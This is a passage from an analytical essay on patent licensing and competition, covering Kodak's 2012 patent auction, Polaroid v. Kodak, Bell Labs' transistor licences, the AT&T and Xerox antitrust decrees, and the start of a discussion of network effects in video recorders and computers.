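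Kodak hired 284 Partners, which had also valued Nortel's patents. The firm forecast that Kodak's patents would bring in $3.07 billion from 2012 to 2020, and put their present value at $2.2 billion to $2.6 billion. Michael Lasinski, who ran the firm, called this "very conservative".

That description was generous, because the forecast works out at about $340 million a year and Kodak had received only $40 million from licensing in the first nine months of 2011. If the income arrived evenly, the valuation implies a discount rate of only about 3.5% to 7%. In 2010 Kodak used rates of 15% to 28% to value its own divisions, which would have cut the estimate to $1.1–1.6 billion. 284 Partners had already lowered its forecast to allow for risk, so a rate below Kodak's was reasonable, but the result still depended on Kodak repeating its best years.

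Kodak filed for bankruptcy on 19 January 2012, days after suing Apple, HTC and Fujifilm and one day after suing Samsung again. The lawsuits should have encouraged those companies to buy the patents, but Apple countersued and claimed to own some of them, because Apple and Kodak had developed the QuickTake camera together. The bankruptcy court let the patent sale go ahead, and by early July Kodak had about 20 potential bidders.

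The ITC's ruling on the 218 patent came less than three weeks before the auction. Envision IP, a research firm that wasn't involved in the sale, cut its estimate of the portfolio's value by around $1 billion, to $1.4 billion at most. When the auction opened on 8 August, Kodak received two offers, and the higher was reportedly $250 million.

The bidders had formed two groups. Intellectual Ventures, a company that buys patents to license them, led Adobe, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft. RPX, which buys patents to protect its members from lawsuits, led Amazon, Google, HTC, Samsung and Shutterfly.

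Kodak refused both offers. It needed nearly $700 million to repay its creditors and leave bankruptcy, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Kodak to Sell Retail Print Document Imaging Businesses*. It discussed keeping the patents in a new licensing company instead. In November it obtained $793 million in new financing, on condition that the patents raised at least $500 million. By then the two groups had merged and added Fujifilm, Huawei and RIM.

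The merged group offered to meet the $500 million condition if Kodak also licensed the rest of its patents to all twelve members and ended its lawsuits against them. Kodak agreed in December and received $527 million when the deal closed in February 2013. According to IEEE Spectrum, $94 million of this paid for the portfolio, about 4% of the original valuation, and $433 million for the licences, an average of $36 million per member. The parties dropped 16 lawsuits and trade cases.

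Accounts of the sale differ on the number of patents. IEEE Spectrum reports about 1,700 sold and 20,000 licensed, while Printing Impressions' *Kodak Completes Sale of Digital Imaging Patents* reports 1,100 sold and 9,600 kept. The smaller numbers probably exclude non-US patents.

### One buyer

In an ordinary auction, the seller gets at least what the second-highest bidder is willing to pay. If three collectors think a painting is worth $9,000, $8,000 and $5,000, it sells for a little over $8,000. If the three agree to bid together, the price can fall to the lowest amount the owner will accept, which may be very low if the owner needs money urgently. Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony.

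Joint bidding is especially attractive for patents because any number of companies can hold a licence. Most of the bidders mainly wanted to be safe from lawsuits over Kodak's patents, and they could all get that protection by splitting the cost of one purchase.

Kodak couldn't threaten to sell to someone else, because almost every potential buyer was already in the group. It couldn't credibly threaten to sue either, because the case against Apple and RIM had taken two and a half years and Kodak's lenders wouldn't wait that long. This fits Emerson's account of power as dependence, since Kodak badly needed the buyers' money and each of them could manage without the patents.

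Kodak's only bargaining strength was its lenders' condition that the patents sell for at least $500 million. Kodak could truthfully say that a lower price was useless to it, which probably helped raise the offer from $250 million. But the buyers knew the minimum too, and they paid only $27 million above it. They also received licences to thousands of patents that hadn't been for sale.

The merger of the two groups explains only part of the low price, because their separate bids were already about a tenth of the valuation or less. Kodak had lost the 218 ruling, and RPX's Robert Heath said the earlier deals with LG and Samsung had reduced the value of what was left. The larger loss of competition probably came earlier, when about 20 potential bidders became two groups. Robin Feldman, a law professor, saw a danger of collusion in such arrangements. RPX insisted that the deal was legal, and Heath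 said it had done quickly what would have taken a licensor four or five years.

The sale gave Kodak a $283 million profit in the first quarter of 2013, according to Digital Imaging Reporter (2013). Without the gain on the patents and a related write-down, Kodak would have lost about $175 million.

### When patents did stop a rival

Kodak had earlier been the defendant in a patent case that ended very differently. Polaroid introduced instant photography in 1948, and Kodak supplied it with negative material from the early 1950s. The trial judge, Zobel (1986), describes in *Polaroid Corp. v. Eastman Kodak Co* how Polaroid shared its colour research with Kodak under a 1957 agreement. In 1969, after seeing pictures from Polaroid's next system, Kodak gave notice that it would end the agreement and began developing its own instant camera.

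Kodak first planned to develop instant photography without relying on existing patents. At its peak, the project had between 1,300 and 1,400 people, and Kodak dropped a separate instant film after spending $94 million. When Polaroid's SX-70 camera came out in 1972, Kodak bought large quantities and had its teams test them. The next year, a Kodak committee advised that fears of "potential patent infringement" should not constrain development. Kodak's instant cameras went on sale in April 1976, and Polaroid sued.

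Judge Zobel ruled in 1985 that Kodak had infringed seven valid patents, out of about 150 that Polaroid held on instant cameras and film. She ordered Kodak to stop infringing them from 9 January 1986. Kodak asked to continue while it appealed but was refused (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, *Polaroid Corporation v. Eastman Kodak Company*, 1987), and it left the business. In 1990 another judge awarded Polaroid $909 million (Los Angeles Times, *Polaroid Wins $909 Million From Kodak*, 1990). The amount was later given as $873 million.

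Polaroid's patents were probably no better written than Kodak's. Of the ten patents at trial, two were invalid and Kodak didn't infringe a third. But Polaroid had invented most of the product itself, so it held many of the patents a competitor needed. A thousand engineers and chemists couldn't get around all of them, whereas Apple's next iPhone was already outside claim 15. Polaroid also sold instant cameras and film, so it had far more to gain from removing its only large rival than from charging it a fee. Unlike Kodak in 2012, it could also wait.

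Kodak sold instant cameras freely for almost ten years before Polaroid had the market to itself again. By then, one-hour photo shops and automatic 35-millimetre cameras were taking Polaroid's customers, and Polaroid had no patents covering either.

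## An owner that stayed in its own market: Bell Labs and the transistor

Polaroid used its patents to shut out a rival, and Kodak used its own to collect fees from companies it couldn't shut out. AT&T, the American telephone company, did little of either with the transistor. It announced the invention about six months after its researchers made it and later, for a modest fee, taught other companies to manufacture it.

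AT&T and its subsidiaries formed the Bell System. Western Electric made the system's equipment, and Bell Labs did its research. In the early 1950s, the system owned or controlled 98% of American long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. It employed about 750,000 people, and its 1950 revenue of $5.3 billion equalled 1.9% of US GDP. These figures come from *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021), a study of the transistor licences.

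Regulators set telephone prices to cover the Bell System's costs plus a fair return on its investment. If a telephone company has invested $1 billion and regulators allow it a 6% return, it earns $60 million a year. A cheaper component that saves $10 million a year raises its profit to $70 million until regulators next revise prices, when profit falls back to $60 million. The company gains from the delay and from any extra customers that lower prices attract, so it can profit from the component without selling it to anyone else.

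### Six months of secrecy

Bell Labs physicists John Bardeen and Walter Brattain got the first transistor to work on 16 December 1947. They pressed two gold contacts onto a slab of germanium, and a signal entering at one contact came out of the other up to 100 times stronger, according to the Computer History Museum's *1947*. Telephone equipment and radios had relied on vacuum tubes to amplify signals, but tubes were bulky, used a lot of power and often burned out.

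The next month their colleague William Shockley conceived a different design, the junction transistor, which was the one that mattered commercially. *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors* (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997) explains that the original type had almost no commercial impact for a decade, and that only Western Electric seriously tried to make it in quantity.

Bell Labs kept the transistor secret at first so that it could file for patents. *True Genius* (Hoddeson, 2002) reports that Mervin Kelly, a senior executive who later became its president, copied the secrecy procedures of the wartime atomic bomb project. Bardeen and Brattain worried that researchers at Purdue University would publish before them. Bray (1997), who had worked at Purdue, recalls that his group had already observed some of the same effects without understanding them. So Bell's lead in basic science may have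 been fairly short even before it shared anything.

The US military could have extended the secrecy. On 23 June 1948, a week before the press conference, Ralph Bown of Bell Labs showed the transistor to a group of officers. PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999) recounts that he told them about the planned announcement but didn't ask for permission. Brattain later said, "They had to take action if they wanted to stop it." Some officers wanted to classify the transistor, but none formally objected, and Bell went ahead.

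### The $25,000 licence

In September 1951 about 300 scientists and engineers attended a symposium at Bell Labs that concentrated on military uses of the transistor. They learned what transistors could do but not how to make them. One of them, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft, recalls in SMECC's *Attending the 1951 Symposium* that Bell shared its deepest manufacturing secrets only with companies that signed a licence.

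A licence cost $25,000, which Bell credited against future royalties. The royalty was 5% of the transistor's selling price until Bell cut it to 2% in 1953. The fee therefore covered the royalties on a company's first $500,000 of sales at the old rate, or $1.25 million at the new one. Bell waived royalties on transistors for hearing aids in honour of Alexander Graham Bell's work on such devices.

In April 1952, more than 100 people from the licensed companies spent nine days learning the manufacturing methods, with a visit to Western Electric's new transistor factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania. Engineers called the published proceedings "Ma Bell's Cookbook", according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*.

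EEJournal, an electronics publication, found counts of the licensees ranging from 20 to 40 and settled on the figures in Bell's own history, 26 American companies and 14 foreign ones. Forty advances would have brought in $1 million, about 0.02% of the Bell System's 1950 revenue, so AT&T can hardly have been licensing for the money.

Texas Instruments, then a small company, signed a license to make transistors in February 1952. It soon hired Gordon Teal, who had developed a way to grow the pure germanium crystals that transistors needed. In October 1954 its transistors went into the first transistor radio on sale in the US, the Regency TR-1, which cost $49.95 and sold over 100,000 units, according to the Computer History Museum.

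The Japanese company that became Sony started in 1946 with 20 people. Its co-founder Masaru Ibuka heard about the licences on a trip to the US in 1952, but couldn't get a meeting with Bell Labs or Western Electric. His partner Akio Morita reopened the negotiations in 1953. They took about a year, partly because the Japanese government had to approve sending the $25,000 abroad, according to EBSCO's *Akio Morita*. The museum lists Sony among the companies at the April 1952 symposium, which is probably a mistake. By 1957 Sony had a pocket radio that went on to sell over 1.5 million units.

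### What the licences changed

Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger tested whether the licences led to more inventions that built on the transistor. They counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's transistor patents, since a citation usually shows that a new invention draws on an earlier one.

They started with 110 patents that Bell's transistor researchers had published by 1952, and removed 27 that wartime secrecy orders had delayed. They could match 72 of the rest with other companies' patents from the same year, in the same technical field and with the same number of citations before 1952. Their estimate of the licences' effect is:

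(rise in citations to Bell's patents) − (rise in citations to the matched patents)

Subtracting the second rise removes changes that affected both groups, such as a general increase in patenting. The two groups received similar numbers of citations until the 1952 symposium, when citations to Bell's patents jumped. The extra citations equaled about 135% of the matched patents' average.

The table divides the extra citations by the type of company or inventor citing Bell, and these groups overlap. The shares and the last row's percentage are calculated from the study's estimates.

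| Who cited Bell's patents | Share of the extra citations | Increase over the matched average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone outside Bell | 100% | 136% |
| Companies at the 1951 or 1952 symposium | 33% | 612% |
| Companies at neither symposium | 67% | 99% |
| Neither at a symposium nor among the first licensees | 60% | 112% |
| Young and small companies | 30% | 94% |

The companies at the symposia responded far more strongly than others, but they had chosen to come, or Bell had chosen them, because they were already interested in transistors. Most of the extra citations still came from companies that had not attended. Nagler and colleagues think the patents and published proceedings taught these companies enough to build on the transistor without attending.

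They also write that young and small companies accounted for a disproportionate share of the increase, but their numbers don't support this. Such companies supplied 44% of the citations to the matched patents but only 30% of the extra citations to Bell's. Sony was therefore not typical of the companies that produced the new patents.

None of the increase came from telecommunications. The researchers attribute this to Bell's continued exclusion of competitors from telephone equipment, which gave other companies little reason to invent for that market. AT&T was sharing the transistor with companies that made radios, hearing aids and computers, while the market it depended on stayed closed.

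The transistor was so unusual that no other patent makes a very good comparison, so the researchers also compared citations to the same Bell patents from inside and outside telecommunications. Again, only citations from outside the industry rose strongly. The researchers can't tell whether the licences led to more inventions or just earlier ones, and they can't fully separate the effect of the licences from that of the training. Price seems to have mattered less than access, because citations didn't increase further when a 1956 consent decree settling an antitrust case made these patents free.

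### Shockley and Fairchild

Bell could not charge a royalty on the knowledge its researchers took with them when they left. Shockley left to start his own transistor company in 1956, in a converted hut in Mountain View, California. According to Riordan (2007), Shockley could still ask former colleagues, including Bell's head of device development, Jack Morton, to come and advise his staff.

Shockley recruited talented young scientists but was a difficult manager. In 1957 eight of them, including Robert Noyce, Gordon Moore and Jean Hoerni, left to found Fairchild Semiconductor with money from an East Coast camera and instrument company. At Fairchild, Hoerni developed a way to make transistors under a protective layer of silicon dioxide. This led to Noyce's version of the integrated circuit, or microchip, which puts many transistors on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby, who had attended the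 1952 symposium for another licensee, had built a microchip by hand at Texas Instruments in September 1958. Shockley's company never did well, and Clevite, an industrial manufacturer, had bought it by 1960. Noyce and Moore founded Intel in 1968.

The licence study suggests that departing staff mattered little, because inventors who had patented for Bell, or who were connected through shared patents to people who had, accounted for none of the extra citations. But most of Fairchild's founders had never worked for the Bell System, so the study would probably count many of their patents as unrelated to Bell. It also covers only citations to patents from 1952 or earlier, and Shockley took newer knowledge with him. Skilled people probably mattered more than the citation counts suggest, although nobody knows how much more.

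### The solar cell, the charge-coupled device and Unix

Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954. It was far too expensive for ordinary electricity supply, but satellites had few other sources of power. Hoffman Electronics, a Californian company that acquired a licence, supplied cells for the Vanguard 1 satellite in 1958. AT&T used solar cells on its communications satellite, Telstar, in 1962, and left the wider market to others.

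Willard Boyle and George Smith invented the charge-coupled device at Bell Labs in 1969 while looking for a new kind of computer memory. It proved most useful as a light sensor. Fairchild made the sensor in Kodak's 1975 camera, and Sony later mass-produced such sensors.

Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began developing Unix, an operating system, at Bell Labs in the same year. The consent decree kept AT&T out of the computer business, so it licensed Unix to universities cheaply. The University of California, Berkeley, developed its own version, and Sun Microsystems built a workstation business on it. AT&T did not seriously try to sell Unix until the 1980s, and it sold the rights to Novell, a software company, in 1993.

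### Why AT&T shared the transistor

Many writers attribute AT&T's openness to its fear of antitrust law. In 1949 the US government sued to break up the Bell System. High prices for transistor licences would have drawn attention to its market power, and PBS reports that Kelly wanted to show that Bell shared its inventions willingly. Bell offered the licences while the suit was pending, which fits this explanation. But the suit can't explain why Bell resisted military secrecy in 1948, before it was filed.

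Bell's engineers had another reason to license the transistor. Morton argued that AT&T would benefit from improvements made elsewhere, and Kelly agreed that many laboratories would improve the transistor faster than one. The same argument appears in internal memos, but these were written a decade later, when the policy already looked wise. If Bell learned a great deal from its licensees, its own patents might have built more on the transistor after 1952, but Nagler and colleagues find that Bell's citations to its own transistor patents barely changed. Bell could still have gained by using better methods without patenting anything.

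The telephone business had a use for better transistors. Kelly wrote in Bell Laboratories Record's *The Transistor* (1958) that almost a third of the Labs' work for the Bell System went into developing and applying transistor-based communications technology. The most common vacuum tubes each needed 0.5 to 5 watts to heat a part that transistors didn't have, and he expected transistors to become cheaper to make than tubes. But after ten years, he still expected much of the benefit to come later.

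Regulation made sharing the transistor less costly for AT&T, which could earn a steady return from telephones without any income from radios. But regulation also gave AT&T a reason to keep the transistor to itself and enter unregulated markets. Its profit on telephone service was limited, while a monopoly on transistors for radios and computers might have earned it much more. AT&T probably didn't try mainly because of the antitrust suit, with the engineers' hopes making the decision easier to accept inside the company.

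### Was it a failure?

The transistor was a success by the measure AT&T's managers probably cared about most. AT&T was the largest corporation in the world in 1974, with revenue of $26 billion, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The End of AT&T*. It kept its telephone monopoly until another antitrust suit led to its break-up in 1984.

AT&T gave up a chance to dominate the chip industry, but probably a smaller one than it seems. IBM, General Electric and the electronics company RCA already had cross-licences with Bell, so AT&T would have struggled to keep its patents from three of its strongest potential competitors. The two main transistor patents, from 1950 and 1951, would have expired in the late 1960s. Restricting their use might also have slowed the industry. Some historians argue that James Watt's patent delayed better steam engines for years, though others dispute this.

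AT&T's handling of the microchip looks more like a mistake. Morton, who had argued for sharing the transistor, failed to see the potential of chips with many components. The abstract of *How Bell Labs Missed the Microchip* (Riordan, 2006) describes him as so intimidating that colleagues did not challenge his wrong decisions. It suggests that this decision seriously harmed AT&T and may have contributed to its break-up. Charging more for transistor licences in 1952 would not have prevented that mistake.

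## Courts and regulators that open the invention to rivals: AT&T and Xerox

AT&T licensed the transistor while the US government was suing to break the company up. The 1956 settlement of that suit went much further, requiring AT&T to license every patent it then owned, free of charge, to any company that asked. In 1975 the FTC obtained a similar order requiring Xerox to license its copier patents to anyone who applied. Both were consent decrees, which are legally binding settlements reached without a trial verdict. Their main remedy was compulsory licensing, a legal duty to let others use one's patents for free or for a limited fee.

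Economists have found that after the AT&T decree, inventors made more use of the company's patents in many fields, but not in telephone equipment, the business the government had sued over. After the Xerox order, by contrast, rivals moved directly into copiers.

### The telephone equipment suit

The government's complaint against AT&T, filed on 14 January 1949, concerned telephone equipment rather than telephone calls. AT&T's operating companies bought all their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, which had more than 90% of the market. The complaint alleged that AT&T also refused to license its patents to competitors. According to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), the government wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T, split it into three competing companies, and have AT&T buy equipment by competitive bidding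 and license its patents at reasonable royalties.

The Defense Department opposed a break-up. Bell Labs had helped develop the Allies' radar and was running one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories. In early 1952 AT&T got the case frozen, with the department's support, by arguing that the Korean War effort needed the company. After President Eisenhower took office in 1953, AT&T lobbied for dismissal. The Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, asked the company to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". The list AT&T submitted in June 1954 contained only one major concession, licensing its patents at reasonable royalties.

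The decree of 24 January 1956 required AT&T to license its existing patents for free and its later ones at reasonable royalties, and barred it from every business except telecommunications. The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. They were not available to General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had cross-licences with AT&T. AT&T kept Western Electric.

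Investors seem to have thought AT&T got a good deal. Its shares rose about 11% relative to other companies in the Dow Jones index in early 1954, when its managers were discussing a settlement with Brownell, and the decree had no lasting effect on the share price. Share prices move for many reasons, but critics at the time also thought the terms were weak. Stanley Barnes, who oversaw the case, had called licensing at reasonable rates "only good window dressing" because Western Electric's position was already secure. A witness told Congress, "It is rather a useless thing to be permitted to manufacture under patent" when nobody will buy the product. In 1959 a House subcommittee concluded that the decree had left the equipment monopoly in place.

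AT&T did care about the patents, though. In early 1955 it began delaying its applications at the patent office, because a patent issued after the decree could still earn royalties.

### What inventors did with AT&T's patents

Watzinger and colleagues measured follow-on innovation, meaning later inventions that build on an earlier one, by comparing other companies' citations to 4,533 AT&T patents from before the suit with citations to 70,180 matched patents. Some of them later applied the same matching method to the transistor licences. Both groups of patents received citations at nearly the same rate until 1954.

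Before 1955 a matched patent received an average of 0.183 citations a year. AT&T's patents received 0.004 fewer. Older patents attract less interest, and the matched patents' average fell by 0.064 in 1955–1960. Without the decree, an AT&T patent should therefore have received:

0.183 − 0.004 − 0.064 = 0.115 citations a year

It actually received 0.020 more, or 17%. That is one extra citation a year for every 50 patents, or about 940 over six years if the effect was the same for all 7,820. The researchers value the additional inventions at up to $5.7 billion, but this assumes that none of them would have existed without the decree.

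Young and small companies and individual inventors, defined as those with a first patent less than ten years old and fewer than ten patents before 1949, increased their citations to AT&T's patents by 32%. Everyone else's citations rose by about 6%, too little to distinguish from no change. The newcomers made only a third of all citations to AT&T's patents but accounted for about 70% of the increase. AT&T had previously charged royalties of 1% to 6% and preferred to swap patents, which large companies could do but start-ups usually could not because they had none.

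The best evidence that the decree caused the increase comes from General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, which were unaffected because they already had patent agreements with AT&T. They accounted for 12% of citations to AT&T's patents, and their citations didn't rise. If the increase had happened only because AT&T worked in fields that were about to boom, their citations should have risen too.

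The timing is a weaker point, because citations began to rise in 1955, a year before the decree. Watzinger and colleagues explain that companies could have known the likely terms from May 1954. But the first press report appeared in May 1955, and small inventors were probably the last to hear about private negotiations.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Another version of the study, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, puts the increase in citations at 7% instead of 17%. The version in an economics journal (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) again reports the main finding, a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

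About 42% of the patents in the decree were mainly useful for telephones and telegraphs, but almost none of the extra citations came from inventions in that field. AT&T's operating companies refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric hadn't made, so a competitor with a free licence still had no customers. AT&T gave up patents and the chance to enter other industries, but it kept its dominance in telephones for almost three more decades.

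### The complaint against Xerox

Xerox held more than 2,000 copier patents and refused to license any other manufacturer of plain-paper copiers. The office machine company SCM claimed that Xerox had turned down its requests for a license in 1964 and 1969 (*SCM Corp. v. Xerox Corp*, 1978). Xerox sued IBM as soon as it introduced a plain-paper copier in 1970, and sued Litton Industries in 1972 (Mamrak, 2023, *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation*).

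The FTC filed its complaint against Xerox in late 1972. According to the complaint, published in *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1975), Xerox had 95% of 1971 revenue from plain-paper copiers and their supplies. The share depends on how the market is defined. Xerox had 86% of revenue from all office copiers, including those that needed coated paper, and 60% when supplies for all of them are included.

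Some of the charges concerned Xerox's pricing, since it leased its machines, discouraged customers from buying them, and gave discounts to those who took several. Others concerned its patents, which the FTC said formed a structure of "great size, complexity, and obscurity of boundaries". Xerox had allegedly tried to replace expired patents with new ones that covered the same ground, and had offered licences that effectively limited rivals to coated-paper or slow machines. Goetz and Schwartz (2011), in a chapter on the case, focus on the charge that the patents were so extensive and unclear that they eliminated effective competition.

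In *Van Dyk Research Corp. v. Xerox Corp* (1979), another private suit, Xerox argued that it had earned its position through foresight, risk-taking and innovation, and that customers preferred to rent. This was partly true, since Xerox had spent more than its total earnings in the 1950s on developing the 914. In *Compulsory Licensing* (2019), the economist Richard Gilbert says he thinks the FTC's case was unusual and notes that the complaint didn't allege the kind of exclusionary conduct that US law now requires for a monopolization case.

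Xerox settled without admitting it had broken the law. Its chief executive, Peter McColough, later said he wanted the company to be able to concentrate on its business again. The FTC accepted one agreement, withdrew its acceptance after public comments, and approved a revised version in July 1975.

### What Xerox had to share

The order covered Xerox's existing copier patents in the US and abroad, and new ones for several years. Each licensee could choose three patents to use free. For each additional patent in a product, Xerox could charge up to 0.5% of the licensee's net revenue from that product, with a limit of 1.5%. For a copier that used n patents, with n above three, the highest possible royalty was:

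the smaller of 0.5% × (n − 3) and 1.5%

A rival that received $5,000 for a copier would owe nothing if it used three Xerox patents, up to $50 if it used five, and up to $75 if it used six or more.

The order had several other terms:

- **Patents in return.** Xerox could ask for a licence to one of the rival's patents for each of its own after the first three, usually with a delay of at least four years. The rival could charge a reasonable royalty.
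- **Know-how.** For five years, licensees could have the blueprints, formulas and manuals that Xerox used to make and repair its copiers, at roughly the cost of collecting and copying them. IBM had no right to these.
- **Staff.** For ten years Xerox could not use contracts to stop its American copier employees from joining rivals, though it could still protect its trade secrets.
- **Takeovers.** For ten years Xerox could not buy other copier companies, with a few exceptions.

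The FTC left most of Xerox's pricing alone. Xerox could still lease copiers, for example, but had to announce a selling price for a new copier when it began taking lease orders.

### Japanese companies and small copiers

More than a dozen companies entered the copier market in the 1970s, and prices for plain-paper copiers fell by more than 30% between 1972 and 1977. The decree can't explain all of this, since IBM and Litton had entered before it and Kodak released its first copier the same year.

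Robin Mamrak's *Patents, Antitrust, and Innovation*, in the Journal of Industrial Economics, tests whether the order led to more invention. It finds that other companies' patenting rose disproportionately in the technologies most likely to contain copier inventions. Japanese competitors drove the increase, and their patents became more novel and diverse as they started developing smaller desktop copiers.

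In his 2023 working paper, he divided patents into 2,210 narrow technology categories and calculated what share of each category's unexpired patents Xerox had to license. He compared patent applications other than Xerox's from 1970 to 1985 in categories within the same broader class. Before 1975 the categories followed similar trends. Afterwards, each additional percentage point of licensed patents was associated with about 0.19 more applications a year. A category in which Xerox had to license 10% of the patents would therefore gain about two applications a year, compared with an average of 15 in all categories.

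The total comes to about 160 extra patents a year, an increase of 1.4%. This probably understates the effect on copiers, because the categories also cover many unrelated products. But the comparison can't completely rule out that Japanese companies would have moved into copiers in those years even without the decree. The published version measures exposure to the order somewhat differently, so its estimates may not match these figures exactly.

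The gains went mainly to established Japanese companies that already had many copier patents. Japanese start-ups and American companies as a group didn't benefit. Canon, Ricoh and others entered with cheap machines for offices that made few copies, a market Xerox had neglected, while IBM and Kodak mostly competed for high-volume customers. Mamrak found that Japanese applicants were more likely to use words associated with small copiers in their patents, which supports this account.

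Xerox filed an estimated 16 to 30 fewer patents a year after 1975, far less than the increase among its rivals.

### Why the two cases came out differently

The table uses Watzinger and colleagues' estimates for AT&T and Mamrak's for Xerox.

| | AT&T, 1956 | Xerox, 1975 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patents opened | 7,820 | More than 2,000 |
| Royalty on existing patents | None | None on three, then up to 1.5% in total |
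| Could a rival reach customers? | Not for telephone equipment | Yes |
| Innovation in the target industry | No clear increase | Increased |
| Who gained most | Young and small companies in other industries | Established Japanese copier makers |

The two cases differed mainly in what kept rivals out. AT&T still controlled the customers for telephone equipment after it opened its patents. Copier customers were ordinary offices that could buy from anyone, but for most of the 1960s Xerox's patents had stopped other companies from offering a machine. Charles River Associates' *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026), a summary from the consulting firm where Mamrak works, gives the same explanation and adds that entrants also had to be well placed to use the technology, as the Japanese companies were.

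This explanation fits the evidence well, but it rests largely on two cases that also differed in other ways. The decrees came almost twenty years apart and set different royalties, and AT&T was a regulated monopoly. The researchers did check whether ideas for telephone technology had run out, which is unlikely because citations to AT&T's telephone patents followed a similar trend to citations to its other patents.

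Microsoft's 2002 settlement with the US government required it to license the protocols that Windows computers used to communicate with its server software. Gilbert reports that only a few dozen companies signed licences. The licences mattered little because the protocols weren't the main obstacle. Rival servers running Linux, a free operating system, became popular anyway, because any browser could reach them through common internet standards.

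Differences in the products may explain why small companies gained from the AT&T decree but not from the Xerox order. Copiers, like CT scanners, needed factories and repair services, which Canon and Ricoh could provide more easily than a new company. Many inventions that built on AT&T's patents were in fields such as measuring instruments and audio equipment, where a small company could probably start with less manufacturing and repair capacity.

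### Did the order give copiers to Japan?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, thinks the FTC destroyed American leadership in copiers. Its 2025 paper *US Antitrust as an Anti-Competitiveness Weapon* points out that Xerox invented the product, created tens of thousands of well-paid jobs and exported more copiers than the United States imported. It argues that the FTC punished success and that Japanese companies took most of what Xerox lost. It also cites Mamrak's finding that Japanese companies made almost all of the gains in innovation.

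That finding is correct, but some of ITIF's other claims don't fully match the record:

- **Market share.** ITIF reports that Xerox's US share fell from about 95% to under 14% within four years. The 95% is a share of revenue in 1971. Mamrak cites an estimate that Xerox's share of net new placements, the additional machines going into offices, fell from nearly 100% in 1972 to under 20% in 1977. If ITIF's lower figure is also for new machines, it can't be compared with the 95%. Suppose a company has 95 of the 100 machines in use and then places 20 of the next 100. Its share of new machines is 20%, but it still has 115 of 200 machines, or 57.5%.
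- **Know-how.** ITIF claims that Xerox had to give Japanese competitors drawings for existing and future machines. The order let Xerox limit the use of its know-how to manufacturing in the US. It covered know-how that existed in 1975 and anything Xerox later shared with other American manufacturers or sellers of copiers, but not every future design.
- **Profits.** ITIF calls Xerox's profits modest because its 1968 profit margin, 11.1% of revenue, was slightly below the corporate average. According to the FTC, Xerox's shareholders earned an average after-tax return of 21.2% a year on their equity from 1967 to 1971, and in 1971 the company ranked about 17th among American industrial firms by that measure.

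Gilbert defends the decree mainly by pointing to what customers gained. Before 1975, Xerox mostly made copiers faster and improved their quality. Entrants then introduced different kinds of copier, such as Kodak's machine with a document feeder and Savin's small "convenience copier". Gilbert also quotes Willard Tom, a lawyer who thought the FTC had largely taken the wrong course but said its remedy did "quite a bit of good" by breaking up patents that might have protected Xerox indefinitely.

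Mamrak makes a similar argument in an article for a general audience. He accepts that concerns about foreign competitors are worth investigating, but attributes the Japanese companies' success to their business model rather than their nationality. American customers got cheaper and better copiers regardless of who made them.

ITIF concedes that consumers gained but disputes that consumer benefit should be the standard. The disagreement is partly about values, but it also depends on what would have happened if Xerox had kept its patents to itself. Xerox would probably have held more of the fast-copier market for some years. It is less likely that it would have made the small machines, which its leases gave it little reason to develop. Neither Gilbert nor ITIF estimates how many American jobs the decree eliminated or how much American offices saved, so the overall effect on the US economy remains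 uncertain.

The AT&T decree is evidence against a general rule that compulsory licensing favours foreign companies. Foreign companies could use AT&T's patents free but received no technical help, and their citations increased less than those of companies that received both. Gordon Moore of Intel credited AT&T's antitrust troubles with helping the American chip industry get started. Gilbert presents this remark as praise for the 1956 decree, but the longer quotation in Watzinger and colleagues' paper refers to the 1949 suit and the licensing that followed it. The earlier date makes more sense, because companies could license the transistor several years before the decree.

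### What happens to the inventor's incentives

The other common objection is that companies will invent less if a government may give their patents away. Bell Labs grew after the decree, from 10,000 staff in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960, though it shifted its research towards telecommunications. But AT&T could earn a regulated return from its telephone business whatever happened to its patents, and Watzinger and colleagues doubt that other companies would react the same way.

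Gilbert reviews several studies of companies without that protection. During the First World War, the US effectively confiscated German-owned patents. The German companies that lost patents later increased their research spending and filed 30% more patents, and American inventors patented about 20% more in the affected fields. Of six merger settlements that required licensing, only one led to a significant fall in the company's patenting. An older study of antitrust decrees found that companies filed fewer patents afterwards but did not reduce their research spending.

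Despite these results, Gilbert strongly opposes using compulsory licensing widely. Officials would have to set prices, and disputes over know-how could last for years. He also expects frequent use to weaken the incentive to invent. The studies can't settle this, because they mostly follow companies that had done their research before they knew they would have to share it.

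## Rivals that license widely: Betamax and the Macintosh

AT&T and Xerox opened their patents under antitrust settlements, but JVC, a Japanese electronics company, and Microsoft chose to license their products to other manufacturers. JVC's VHS video recorder overtook Sony's earlier Betamax, and Microsoft's Windows overtook Apple's earlier Macintosh.

Video recorders and computers both have network effects, meaning each user gains as more people use the same product or make things for it. *Path Dependence*, an article on an economic history website, gives the example of track gauge, which is worth more to a railway when more of the lines it connects to use the same one.

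### How a lead feeds itself

The economist W. Brian Arthur built a simple model of such markets. In Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, buyers arrive one at a time in an unpredictable order, and each chooses once between two technologies. A buyer gets some value from the technology itself, plus a little more for every earlier buyer who chose it. If a buyer's favourite is worth a by itself, its rival is worth b, and each user adds r to either, the buyer gives up the favourite when:

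(rival's users) − (favourite's users) > (a − b) ÷ r

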